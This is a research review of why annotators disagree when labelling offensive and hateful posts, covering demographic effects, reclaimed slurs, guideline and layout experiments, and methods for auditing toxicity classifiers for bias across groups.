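Wang and colleagues analysed three datasets: D3CODE (online comments rated by people in many countries), DICES (conversations with chatbots) and POPQUORN (Reddit comments). Any single demographic characteristic, such as age or gender, explained at most 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item in D3CODE, 1.7% in DICES and 2.6% in POPQUORN. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

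Large differences between groups can produce numbers this small. In the example, the total variance of the labels is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and gender accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of it, or 4%. Two people of the same gender agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a woman and a man agree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A 20-point gap between women and men therefore makes only a 4-point difference in agreement.

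With two groups, the difference in agreement equals the square of the gap between their rates. The 3.1-point difference that Wang and colleagues found would correspond to a typical gap of nearly 18 percentage points. Few people would call it negligible if a platform's classifier wrongly flagged one group's posts at a rate 18 percentage points higher than another's.

Averaging makes such a gap visible. For example, two models might predict the average judgement of n women, one ignoring gender and predicting 0.5 for everybody, the other correctly predicting 0.6 for women. If the women judge independently, the variance of the residuals falls from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for one woman to 0.24/n for the average of n, but the squared error from ignoring gender stays at 0.1² = 0.01.

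| Women in the average | Expected squared error, ignoring gender | Expected squared error, using gender | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2400 | 4% |
| 25 | 0.0196 | 0.0096 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.0124 | 0.0024 | 81% |

Gender is equally informative in all three rows. With one woman, her individual residual is much larger than the group effect. With 100 women, the residuals mostly cancel out, and the group effect accounts for most of the remaining error.

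As with majority voting, a larger sample does not remove a bias that everyone in it shares.

### Predicting labels from a demographic profile

A team that cannot recruit enough annotators from some group might ask a language model to predict how that group's members would label a post. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking models to judge posts with or without the annotator's demographic profile. When they only prompted the models, the profile made almost no difference to predictions of individual labels. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive labels, was 58.7% without a profile and at most 58.9% with one. The profile improved predictions of average labels more. Mean squared error fell from 0.263 to about 0.23 for group averages and from 0.191 to about 0.13 for averages over all annotators.

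This last improvement is surprising, because demographic shifts should largely cancel out across the whole pool. It arose partly because the profiles also improved the models' estimates of the baseline. In reality, 17% of the posts drew objections from fewer than 10% of annotators. The models predicted this for 37% of the posts without profiles and for about 26% with them. Including details about a particular annotator apparently made the models less likely to predict that everyone would agree.

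The models were much worse at predicting how a particular background would affect the reading of a particular post. Models given a profile but not instructed to reason about it nearly always predicted no shift. When instructed to do so, the prompted models guessed the direction of unusual group reactions better than chance, but by less than 4 percentage points.

Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3 8B, instead of only prompting it. They used about 147,000 labels from 2,614 US annotators on five subjective tasks, including rating offensiveness. The model was better at predicting how annotators from the training data would label new texts when given their age, gender, race and education. It did better still when given only an identification number for each annotator.

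For annotators who had not appeared in the training data, the demographic information gave no meaningful advantage over the text alone. The earlier gain was largest for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set, and there was no consistent gain for those with common combinations. The model had evidently used the rare combinations to identify individual annotators, and had learned how those individuals labelled rather than how people of their background did.

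A 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics did not improve a model's predictions once it was given the annotator's identity. The team connected this result to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. But Fleisig and colleagues reported in the same year that demographics did improve predictions of individual ratings, while annotator identification numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

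Larger models might make better use of a profile. But if a characteristic explains 6% of the variation in labels, even a perfect model given only that characteristic could not predict individuals' labels well. Combining several characteristics could explain more, although the failure with new annotators suggests that the four characteristics that Orlikowski and colleagues used add little. Modelling individual annotators from their past labels looks more promising, but requires recruiting those people first.

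The rare combinations also create a privacy problem. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset creators collect and report annotators' demographics and attitudes. If the creators attach this information to disaggregated labels, a reader who knows four ordinary facts about an annotator may be able to find everything that person labelled.

### Differences that change from post to post

A group difference can also disappear when researchers average over posts. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for annotator characteristics that affected ratings across a whole dataset and for others that mattered only with certain kinds of wording. Their statistical model accounted for how strict each annotator was in general and how offensive each post was in general, so a few harsh annotators who labelled many posts could not make their whole group look harsh. The model also pushed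 small or uncertain effects towards zero, leaving only fairly clear ones.

In POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no annotator characteristic had an effect of its own that held up, but some combinations of characteristics and wording did. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In D3CODE, there was weak evidence that women gave higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution.

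Some of these combinations do not reflect real differences in perception. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues traced this to chance, since posts with many such features happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. When the researchers randomly split D3CODE's annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both.

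They also analysed three samples from Kumar and colleagues' survey. Only two annotator characteristics remained in the results for all three: whether the annotator was comfortable seeing the comment and whether they thought the platform should remove it. This is weak evidence about the effect of background, since people who want a comment removed will usually rate it as toxic.

Finding no general effects in two datasets does not prove that there are none. After filtering, POPQUORN had 13,036 ratings from only 262 people, and how well the data can compare age groups depends mainly on the number of people. Pei and Jurgens, who created POPQUORN, had found effects of gender and age. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they allowed for some annotators being stricter than others. Their method reduces false alarms but can also miss small effects.

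Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, instead measure how polarised the ratings of each post are, using an existing measure that detects a second peak in the ratings. The measure takes the largest increase in frequency between neighbouring ratings, moving outwards from the most common rating, and divides it by the frequency of the most common rating. The result is 0 if there is a single peak and 1 at most.

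Suppose the shares of annotators who give a post the ratings 1 to 5 are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Ratings 1 and 5 tie for the main peak, and either gives the same result. Starting at 1, the share changes by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 between successive ratings. The largest rise is 0.3, so polarisation is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If only men chose 1 or 2 and only women chose 4 or 5, each gender's ratings would have a single peak and a polarisation of 0, so gender would account for all the polarisation.

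With few annotators, the measure is erratic. Three people who choose 1, 2 and 4 produce the maximum score of 1, although they may not belong to opposing camps at all. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that estimates improved very little beyond about 20 annotators per comment, which is far more than most datasets have. To allow for chance, they compare a group's average polarisation with that of randomly chosen groups of the same size:

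score = (group's polarisation − random groups' polarisation) / (1 − random groups' polarisation)

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied this to four collections of ratings: Kumar and colleagues' survey, the ratings from *Annotators with Attitudes* and two versions of DICES. Race had significant scores in three of the four. Gender had significant scores in two, including *Annotators with Attitudes*, where the scores were 0.091 for men and −0.244 for women. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, transgender annotators had the highest score of all, 0.53, but they supplied very few ratings. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that race and gender are consistent causes of polarisation.

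The direction of these effects is unclear. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret a positive score to mean that a group disagrees with everyone else, but under their formula it means that the group's members are more divided among themselves than a random group would be. The negative score for women would then mean that women agreed with each other unusually often. For African American annotators, the score was negative in one version of DICES and positive in the other. The significance test is also easy to pass, because it compares the group's score with the mean of many random scores. Drawing more random groups makes that mean more precise, so even a trivial difference can become significant. The study therefore supports a link between polarisation and both race and gender, but provides less evidence about the link's nature or size.

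The conflicting results can all be true. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men find one post offensive, and the percentages are reversed for a second post. Averaged over the two posts, women and men are equally strict, so an analysis finds no general effect of gender, as in two of Maurer and colleagues' datasets. If the posts differ in wording, the analysis can still find an effect of gender that depends on the wording. Gender also helps to explain why annotators disagree about each post separately, which is the kind of pattern Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos look for. They warn against pooling ratings from different comments because opposite disagreements cancel out.

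In the same example, gender explains 4% of the variation in labels for each post, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues found. Gender is a poor basis for predicting a new annotator's label, as Orlikowski and colleagues found for demographics in general. The much stronger correlations in Sap and colleagues' first study are consistent with this, because they concern beliefs, which are closer to the judgement itself than demographics are, and because each is based on an average over five posts of the same carefully chosen kind.

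This explanation shows only that the results are compatible. The studies used different datasets and definitions of offensiveness, and some of the disagreement between them may have simpler causes, such as small samples.

### Disagreement over reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them and now use them among themselves to express friendship or pride. Outsiders may mistake this use for abuse, so a natural remedy is to recruit annotators from the group the slur targets. Chance and colleagues tested whether these in-group annotators agree with each other.

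The researchers recruited participants through organisations for Black, queer and women researchers in AI and machine learning. Each participant chose the n-word, the homophobic f-word or the b-word, and labelled 100 texts containing it. They recorded whether each use was derogatory, whom it targeted and whether they would report it as hate speech, depending on whether the text's author belonged to the group the slur refers to. The researchers received 21 completed annotation tasks and interviewed seven of the annotators.

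Agreement was low for all three words. Chance and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, where 0 is the level expected from random labelling. Annotators still disagreed when they knew the author's identity. On whether to report a text, alpha was 0.18 if the author was a member of the group and 0.15 if not.

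In the interviews, annotators' personal histories and experiences with the words appeared to explain some of the variation. Annotators were also more likely to change their decision according to who had written a text when it discussed one slur, the n-word, than when it discussed another, the f-word.

Perspective API's scores matched the annotators' decisions poorly. For the n-word and the f-word, the scores were closer to annotators' decisions about writers outside the group the slur targets than to their decisions about writers within it. A platform that relied on these scores would risk treating a Black user's reclaimed use of the n-word as if someone who isn't Black had written it.

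A few people who disagree are enough to refute the assumption that members of a group will agree about a slur. But only six to nine people labelled the texts for each word. With six annotators, each person belongs to five of the 15 pairs, so one unusual annotator affects a third of the comparisons. The difference between 0.06 and 0.21 is therefore poor evidence that Black annotators are more divided over the n-word than women are over the b-word.

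The study also cannot show how common each opinion is among Black, LGBTQ or women users, most of whom have no connection to AI research. Chance and colleagues say they did not aim for a representative sample. They also recruited no outsiders for comparison, so it is unclear how outsiders would have differed. They might have agreed even less, or agreed more but misread the texts in the same way.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the task itself. The annotators received no training, on the assumption that people from this field already understood the importance of careful labelling. Many of the texts also gave little indication of who was speaking to whom.

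### What recruiting in-group annotators can change

In-group annotators can correct mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, but only if there are enough of them to affect the vote. Suppose people who know a dialect wrongly flag a harmless post 10% of the time, and people who do not know it do so 60% of the time. If three annotators vote independently, the result depends heavily on how many of them know the dialect.

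| Annotators out of three who know the dialect | Chance that the majority wrongly flags the post |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.648 |
| 1 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.028 |

Adding one knowledgeable person to every panel would make the annotators look more diverse but still leave two in five of these gold labels wrong. A team with few such annotators would do better to give them the posts that need their knowledge than to spread them evenly across the dataset. Maurer and colleagues similarly suggest having many women of different backgrounds label slurs against women.

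Race is an imperfect guide to whether an annotator understands African American English (AAE). Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they considered AAE posts. They suggest including annotators who speak AAE, or who understand that its typical words and forms are not toxic in themselves. A short comprehension test would identify such people more directly than a question about race.

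Annotators' beliefs are harder to deal with. A team could screen out annotators with racist beliefs, which would probably raise the toxicity ratings of anti-Black posts. Screening by general political views would be harder to defend on a platform that serves people of all parties, and would remove many annotators who could apply the rule correctly.

Recruiting annotators from a particular group cannot settle a question on which that group is divided. If half of Black annotators would report a particular use of the n-word and half would not, hiring more of them will give a more accurate measure of the split but not a correct label. The platform still has to decide its rule on reclaimed slurs and explain it to the people who label the posts.

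## Experiments on instructions and task design

A team can change the instructions it gives annotators, but not their backgrounds. Instructions are also easier to study because researchers can assign them at random. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, patience and all other traits, measured or not. If the groups' labels for the same posts then differ by more than chance can explain, the instructions caused the difference.

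Surveys cannot support that conclusion. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how often different groups wanted to remove identical comments. The predicted probability of wanting a comment removed was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants, all higher than for white participants. It was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. Women and Asian participants did not find the comments more toxic than their counterparts did, so something else must explain their stricter answers. That could be experience of harassment, views on free speech or any other difference between the groups.

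When instructions are not randomly assigned, their effect is hard to separate from other differences between the groups or tasks. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a marketing student and a linguistics student labelled tweets without criteria, while two linguistics students received training and written criteria. If the second pair agreed more, the reason could be the criteria, the training or their shared subject. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), every worker first gave 15 tweets a yes-or-no label for hate speech, then sorted 15 other tweets into specific types of hate speech. Any difference between the two tasks could therefore come from the finer categories, practice, tiredness or the change of tweets.

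### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues introduced the distinction between descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own judgement, and prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one written rule whether or not they agree with it. They argued that dataset creators should choose one approach and state which they chose.

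Descriptive labels work like a survey. They can show which posts divide people, and a platform can use them to estimate how many users would accept a decision. But getting a representative range of opinions on a single post may take dozens or even hundreds of annotators. The team also cannot easily tell a sincere minority view from a careless mistake, and merging the labels by majority vote would discard the differences the team set out to record.

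Prescriptive labels suit a platform that must enforce its own policy. When annotators disagree, someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the team can correct either problem. But the rules are hard to write, because no set of guidelines covers every post and whoever chooses the rules may overlook the people they affect most.

Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets that follow neither approach. Waseem and Hovy, for example, gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, but one of them was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. The definition behind the Davidson corpus depended partly on what the tweet's author seemed to intend. When annotators disagree under such rules, nobody can tell whether they hold different opinions or have misread the rules.

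The choice also affects recruitment. Bhandari argues that a precise rule lets a team employ annotators with no experience of the abuse in question, since it leaves them little to decide. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group even when the rule is precise, because annotators fill the gaps in a rule with their own judgement. The second position seems safer, because annotators cannot reliably apply a rule against insults if they do not know whether a phrase is an insult in another dialect.

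### What detailed guidelines change

Röttger and colleagues tested the two approaches by randomly assigning 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson corpus as hateful or not, in the same order. The original annotators had split two to one on every tweet.

The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, and could open detailed guidelines through a link. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition, which described hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

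| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators. A kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would produce agreement of about 67%, so the observed 73.9% is little better than chance.

The prescriptive group differed from the descriptive group in both its question and its guidelines. Either could have raised agreement, so the experiment needed a control group to separate their effects. The control group answered nearly the same question as the prescriptive group, but its members agreed no more than the descriptive group, who gave their own opinions, and disagreed about much the same posts. Asking for an objective judgement and supplying a one-sentence definition was evidently not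 enough to raise agreement, probably because the annotators fell back on their own views.

The experiment does not show which part of the guidelines raised agreement, such as the examples or the treatment of borderline cases. It also used unusually contentious tweets, so detailed guidelines would probably raise agreement less on ordinary ones. Tonneau and colleagues followed the prescriptive approach for their random sample of tweets, with extensive guidelines and a pilot of 100 posts per annotator. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. This is close to the 93.7%, but agreement is much easier to reach on random tweets because most are plainly harmless.

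The results also cast doubt on the original gold labels. The original majority votes split the tweets evenly between the two labels, but the agreement rates and kappas imply that the rarer label made up only about a fifth of the new labels in each group. At least 29% of the new labels in every group must therefore have contradicted the original ones.

### When everyone follows an unfair rule

High agreement may only mean that annotators are applying the same unfair rule. If the guidelines required them to label the n-word as hateful regardless of who used it, they could reach a kappa of 1 while marking every friendly use as hate speech.

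In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 annotators a tutorial that included a tweet asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name "Redskins". The tutorial explained that the tweet was anti-racist and therefore not hate speech, but classed it as offensive language. An annotator who followed that example would label some criticism of racism as offensive, and a classifier trained on those labels could learn to do the same.

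People can, however, read a written rule and challenge it. Kern and colleagues published their tutorial, so any reader can find the example and object to it. If the annotators had instead shared an unwritten assumption that such tweets were offensive, readers would see only the labels. A team that corrects a written rule can also search for the affected posts and relabel them, which is harder when the fault is an unwritten assumption.

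This is a good argument for prescriptive annotation, but it only holds if the guidelines are published. Röttger and colleagues note that it took a whistleblower in 2021 to share 300 pages of guidelines used by Facebook's moderators. The people affected also need a way to get a rule changed, because writing it down makes unfairness easier to prove but doesn't by itself reduce it.

### Telling annotators about dialect and race

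In 2019, Sap and colleagues ran a labelling experiment to separate annotators' judgement from the effects of sampling. They collected five annotations for each of 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta corpora under each of three conditions, using different crowd workers for each condition.

In the control condition, workers received no information about dialect or race. In the dialect condition, they saw the tweet's estimated dialect and instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. In the race condition, the instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race, based on the dialect. All workers then said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

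The table gives the results for AAE tweets. The means count "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

| Condition | "Yes", offensive to anyone | Mean, offensive to anyone | Mean, offensive to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of priming significantly lowered the "offensive to anyone" ratings, but only race priming significantly lowered the "offensive to you" ratings. The 0.30 for dialect, calculated from the published percentages, suggests a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

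Majority voting can turn small changes in individual answers into large changes in gold labels. Suppose each of five independent annotators has a 42.5% chance of answering "yes" for an AAE tweet. The chance of a "yes" majority is then 36%. If race priming lowers the individual chance to 30.1%, the chance of a "yes" majority falls to 16%. Real tweets vary, so the effect on a whole dataset could be larger or smaller.

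The result is good evidence that some labels depend on what annotators assume about the author, but weaker evidence that priming makes labels more accurate. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues warn that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. A worker who had just read about the author's race might have hesitated to call even a real threat offensive. Researchers could check this by including AAE posts that fluent speakers consider abusive. If priming lowered the ratings of those posts too, it would be making annotators more lenient without making them better informed.

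The primed workers also read extra instructions, which may have made them more careful in general. To test this, another group could have read instructions of similar length on a different topic, as Röttger and colleagues used a control group to separate the effects of the question and the guidelines. Neither of the two questions asked whether a tweet broke a rule, so the size of the effect of priming under detailed guidelines is unknown.

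Whether annotators see the rest of the conversation can also affect their labels. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), one group of crowd workers labelled replies after reading the comment each reply answered, and another group labelled the same replies without seeing that comment. Some replies received different labels, including some that one group labelled as hate and the other as opposition to hate. Any two groups of workers would disagree on some labels, but a reply that condemns hate can easily look hateful without the comment it quotes.

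### Screen layout and question order

The layout of a task can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to five versions of one task. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets from a sample of 3,000 in the Davidson corpus, and every tweet received three annotations per version. Annotators could label a tweet as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.

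| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

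The share of hate speech labels was a quarter higher in the fourth layout than in the first. A researcher comparing two datasets labelled using different layouts could mistake such a gap for a difference between platforms or groups of annotators.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have saved effort by ticking one box when both applied, or seeing the two options together may have led them to distinguish the two more sharply. Kern and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct, and said they should have added a version with the options in reverse order.

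The order of the questions mattered most when annotators went through all the tweets twice. They labelled 59.0% as offensive language when that question came first and 54.4% when it came after a full round of hate speech questions. Boredom in the second round may explain this. In the two-screen layouts, order made almost no difference to offensive language labels, and its effect on hate speech labels (29.6% against 28.2%) is uncertain. The paper reports a t-statistic of 5.93, but a simple comparison that treats all the labels as independent gives about 2, and allowing for each annotator's habits would normally reduce that further.

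Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues that found a larger order effect. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. For offensive language, the single screen produced the highest share (40.0%), whereas in the later experiment it produced the lowest. Layout affects labels, but a team cannot yet predict in which direction.

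To see whether the layout also affected classifiers, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, separately on the labels from each of the five layouts. On test labels pooled from all five, balanced accuracy for offensive language was 77.2% after training on single-screen labels and between 79.2% and 80.2% after training on the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Classifiers did not do best on test labels from their own layout, so each does not seem to have learned a distinct rule from its layout. The choice of test labels also affected the scores, and a team that uses one layout throughout would not notice this effect.

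Splitting a task into steps can also give annotators a reason to stop early. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, starts with questions that let annotators skip the rest if a comment is clearly harmless or merely inappropriate, which saves a lot of work. But Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which people gave false answers to shorten a questionnaire, and an annotator could similarly call a difficult comment harmless to avoid explaining it. *ToxiREX* used trained annotators, which may reduce this risk. A team could measure the risk by asking a random share of annotators every question, regardless of their first answers.

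### Examples in the guidelines

Detailed guidelines usually contain examples, and these can narrow what people look for. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets written by crowd workers, mostly questions for language models to answer. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 61% of the items that workers then wrote followed the same pattern.

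The workers might have used those patterns anyway, so Parmar and colleagues also ran a test with ten graduate students. Of the questions about the duration of events, 68% began with "how long" when the instructions included examples and 38% when they did not. In a second task, 32% of questions followed the dominant pattern with examples and 8% without. The sample is very small, though the differences are large.

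Moderation annotators choose labels instead of writing text, so these numbers do not apply to them directly, but the risk is still plausible. All the hate speech examples in the tutorial that Kern and colleagues used contained a slur, and an annotator might infer that hate speech requires one. Every group saw the same tutorial, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone did. Leaving out examples is not an obvious fix, since the short definition without examples in the earlier experiment produced very low agreement. Parmar and colleagues suggest using many varied examples, or showing each worker a different random selection.

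Well-chosen examples could help annotators label posts that describe abuse without committing it. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) compares posts that commit everyday slights against people of another race with posts that recount them. It proposes adding clear examples of both to moderators' guidelines.

In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) found that, on a social network for neighbourhoods, both users and five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. In a follow-up experiment, seeing such a post suppressed gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and their place in it.

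Lee and colleagues then tested guideline reframing, which changes how the guidelines present the decision to people who might flag such a post. It made people across the political spectrum less likely to suppress these posts, so it is more practical than screening annotators by their beliefs. However, it was aimed at ordinary users, who choose whether to flag a post at all. A team adapting it for annotators would need to test it on racist posts too, in case the new wording made people reluctant to flag anything about race.

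### From crowdwork to professional moderation

A team writing a moderation policy should begin with detailed guidelines and test them on posts that divide annotators. Measuring agreement alone would not reveal an unfair rule, so the test set should include harmless AAE, reclaimed slurs and accounts of racism, with reference labels from people who understand them. It should also include real abuse in the same dialects, so that the team can see whether a new instruction reduces false positives only by making annotators miss more violations.

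The team could then randomly assign annotators to the old or new guidelines, keeping the layout the same. Alternatively, it could vary the posts. *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025) used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of each item at once. People and language models chose which of two synthetic posts was more likely to violate a policy. A team could use this design to check whether new guidelines make annotators pay less attention to dialect and more to whether a post contains a threat.

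The number of annotators matters more than the number of labels, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. A standard approximation from survey research is:

effective number of labels = total labels / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of labels per annotator and r is the correlation between labels from the same annotator. If r is 0.1, 2,000 labels from 40 annotators provide about as much information as 339 independent labels. The same number from 200 annotators provides about as much as 1,053.

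Professional teams often have too few annotators to compare guidelines by randomly assigning people to them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used 36 annotators to apply a platform's policy definitions, but only three for each language and country. Giving different guidelines to one of those three, chosen at random, would reveal little, because that person might be stricter than the other two. Annotators could instead each use both versions, on different sets of posts and in random order. But they can't fully forget the first version, so this would work better for small changes than for a completely new rule.

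The same annotators worked through batches of 2,500 tweets, compared with at most 50 tweets per person in the layout experiment. To check their attention, the researchers hid four known violations in each batch, two of them hate speech. An annotator who overlooked half of all hate speech would still catch both hate speech tweets a quarter of the time. Such checks can identify someone who has stopped reading, but they are less likely to detect a gradual change in how an annotator interprets the rule.

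Short experiments with crowd workers cannot show whether priming still works after thousands of posts, or whether reviewers can remember 300 pages of guidelines under time pressure. Professional reviewers may also receive training, feedback and frequent policy updates, any of which could weaken or strengthen the effects. The consequences for users are also uncertain, because Sap and colleagues showed that priming changed labels but did not train a classifier on the new labels to see whether it wrongly flagged fewer AAE posts.

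Platforms can run longer trials. In *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, Kim, McDonald and colleagues worked with the neighbourhood network Nextdoor to randomise which members saw an announcement of community guidelines when they joined certain new groups. A platform could likewise give new reviewer guidelines to randomly chosen teams first, then compare how many of those teams' removals and other teams' removals users successfully appeal. Since many users never appeal, the platform would also need to recheck a random sample of the removed posts.

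## Audits of trained and deployed classifiers

Better labels help users only if classifiers make fewer mistakes about their posts. An audit measures those mistakes by giving a classifier posts with known labels and comparing its errors across groups. Auditors don't need access to the training data or the model's inner workings, so outsiders can test a commercial service much as they would a published model.

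### Conducting an audit

An auditor first decides which groups to compare. Comparing groups of authors can show whether a classifier silences Black users, for example, while comparing the groups that posts target can show whether it misses attacks on Black people. Authors rarely state their race or sexuality, so auditors often infer it, as Sap and colleagues did when they estimated a tweet's dialect from its words.

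The auditor then needs trustworthy labels for the test posts, ideally from people who understand the groups' language. The choice of reviewers can change the result. *Whose Judgments Count?* compared a pool of reviewers matched to Reddit's users with a nationally representative pool. When a majority of five reviewers decided what to remove, the Reddit pool reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 5.0 percentage points less than the national pool did. For men, the difference was 0.8 points. An auditor who treated the Reddit pool's verdicts as correct could miss some of the toxicity that women perceive.

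Once the posts are labelled, the auditor compares error rates between groups. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 harmless posts from group A and 30 of 200 from group B. Its false positive rate is 5% for group A and 15% for group B, a difference the auditor would miss by checking only the overall rate of 6.7% (80 of 1,200). The auditor then uses abusive posts to compare false negative rates in the same way.

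A 10-point gap could still be due to chance if the sample were small. Here the standard error of the difference is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 15 points. If the auditor had only 20 posts from group B and the classifier flagged three, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would include zero. Testing many groups makes chance findings more likely. An auditor who compares eight groups on five systems makes 40 comparisons, and about two will be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no system treats any group differently.

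Finally, the auditor reads the misclassified posts, because different causes can produce the same error rates but need different remedies. Group B might write more borderline posts, or most of its wrongly flagged posts might share one harmless word.

Biased test labels can make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the annotators had wrongly labelled another 40 harmless posts from group B as abusive, and the classifier, trained on similar labels, flagged 30 of them. The audit would count those 30 as correct. Group B's real false positive rate would be 60 / 240, or 25%.

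Mistakes in inferring group membership also distort the measured gap between groups. For example, the true rates might be 15% for group B and 5% for group A. If a fifth of the posts assigned to B came from A, a tenth of those assigned to A came from B, and the mistakes were random, the measured rates would be 13% and 6%, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7. When auditors infer membership from the same words that trigger the classifier, the gap can look too large instead.

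### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

A classifier's error rates depend on the score threshold at which a platform acts, which outsiders often don't know. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that use the classifier's scores directly. Most are based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment outscores every harmless one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

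The three AUC measures differ in which comments they use. In the table, "the group" means comments that mention a particular identity, and "the background" means all other comments.

| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The classifier confuses abuse with harmless comments within the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | The background | The group | Harmless comments about the group score as high as abuse elsewhere, so wrongful flags are likely |
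| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | The group | The background | Toxic comments about the group score as low as harmless comments elsewhere, so misses are likely |

For example, a classifier might give two harmless comments about gay people scores of 0.5 and 0.7, and two toxic comments about other subjects scores of 0.6 and 0.8. Of the four pairs of a harmless and a toxic comment, only one is in the wrong order (0.7 and 0.6), so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. If toxic comments about gay people all score above 0.8, the subgroup AUC is 1. A threshold of 0.75 would correctly separate harmless from toxic comments about gay people but miss the toxic comment at 0.6. Lowering it to 0.55 would catch that comment but wrongly flag the harmless one at 0.7.

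Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw used these measures to compare the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model on 77,000 simple templated sentences. The BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for sentences containing "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The 0.43 means that, in the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" was more likely than not to score higher than a toxic sentence without the word. The BNSP AUC was 1.0 for both words in both versions, so the model erred only by over-flagging.

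A classifier can also score a group's harmless comments too high without ranking them above real abuse. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues compared harmless comments with each other:

negative average equality gap = 1/2 − probability that a harmless background comment outscores a harmless comment from the group

The gap is 0 when neither harmless comments mentioning the group nor harmless background comments tend to score higher, and 0.5 when those mentioning the group always do. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Even in the sixth version, a harmless sentence with that word outscored a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time. People running a site that acts only on very high scores may never notice, but a site that sorts comments by score would push these sentences down the page.

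The team also tested both versions on real comments and found more bias than they had with the templates. The sixth version was better for most identities in comments under 100 characters, but the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths.

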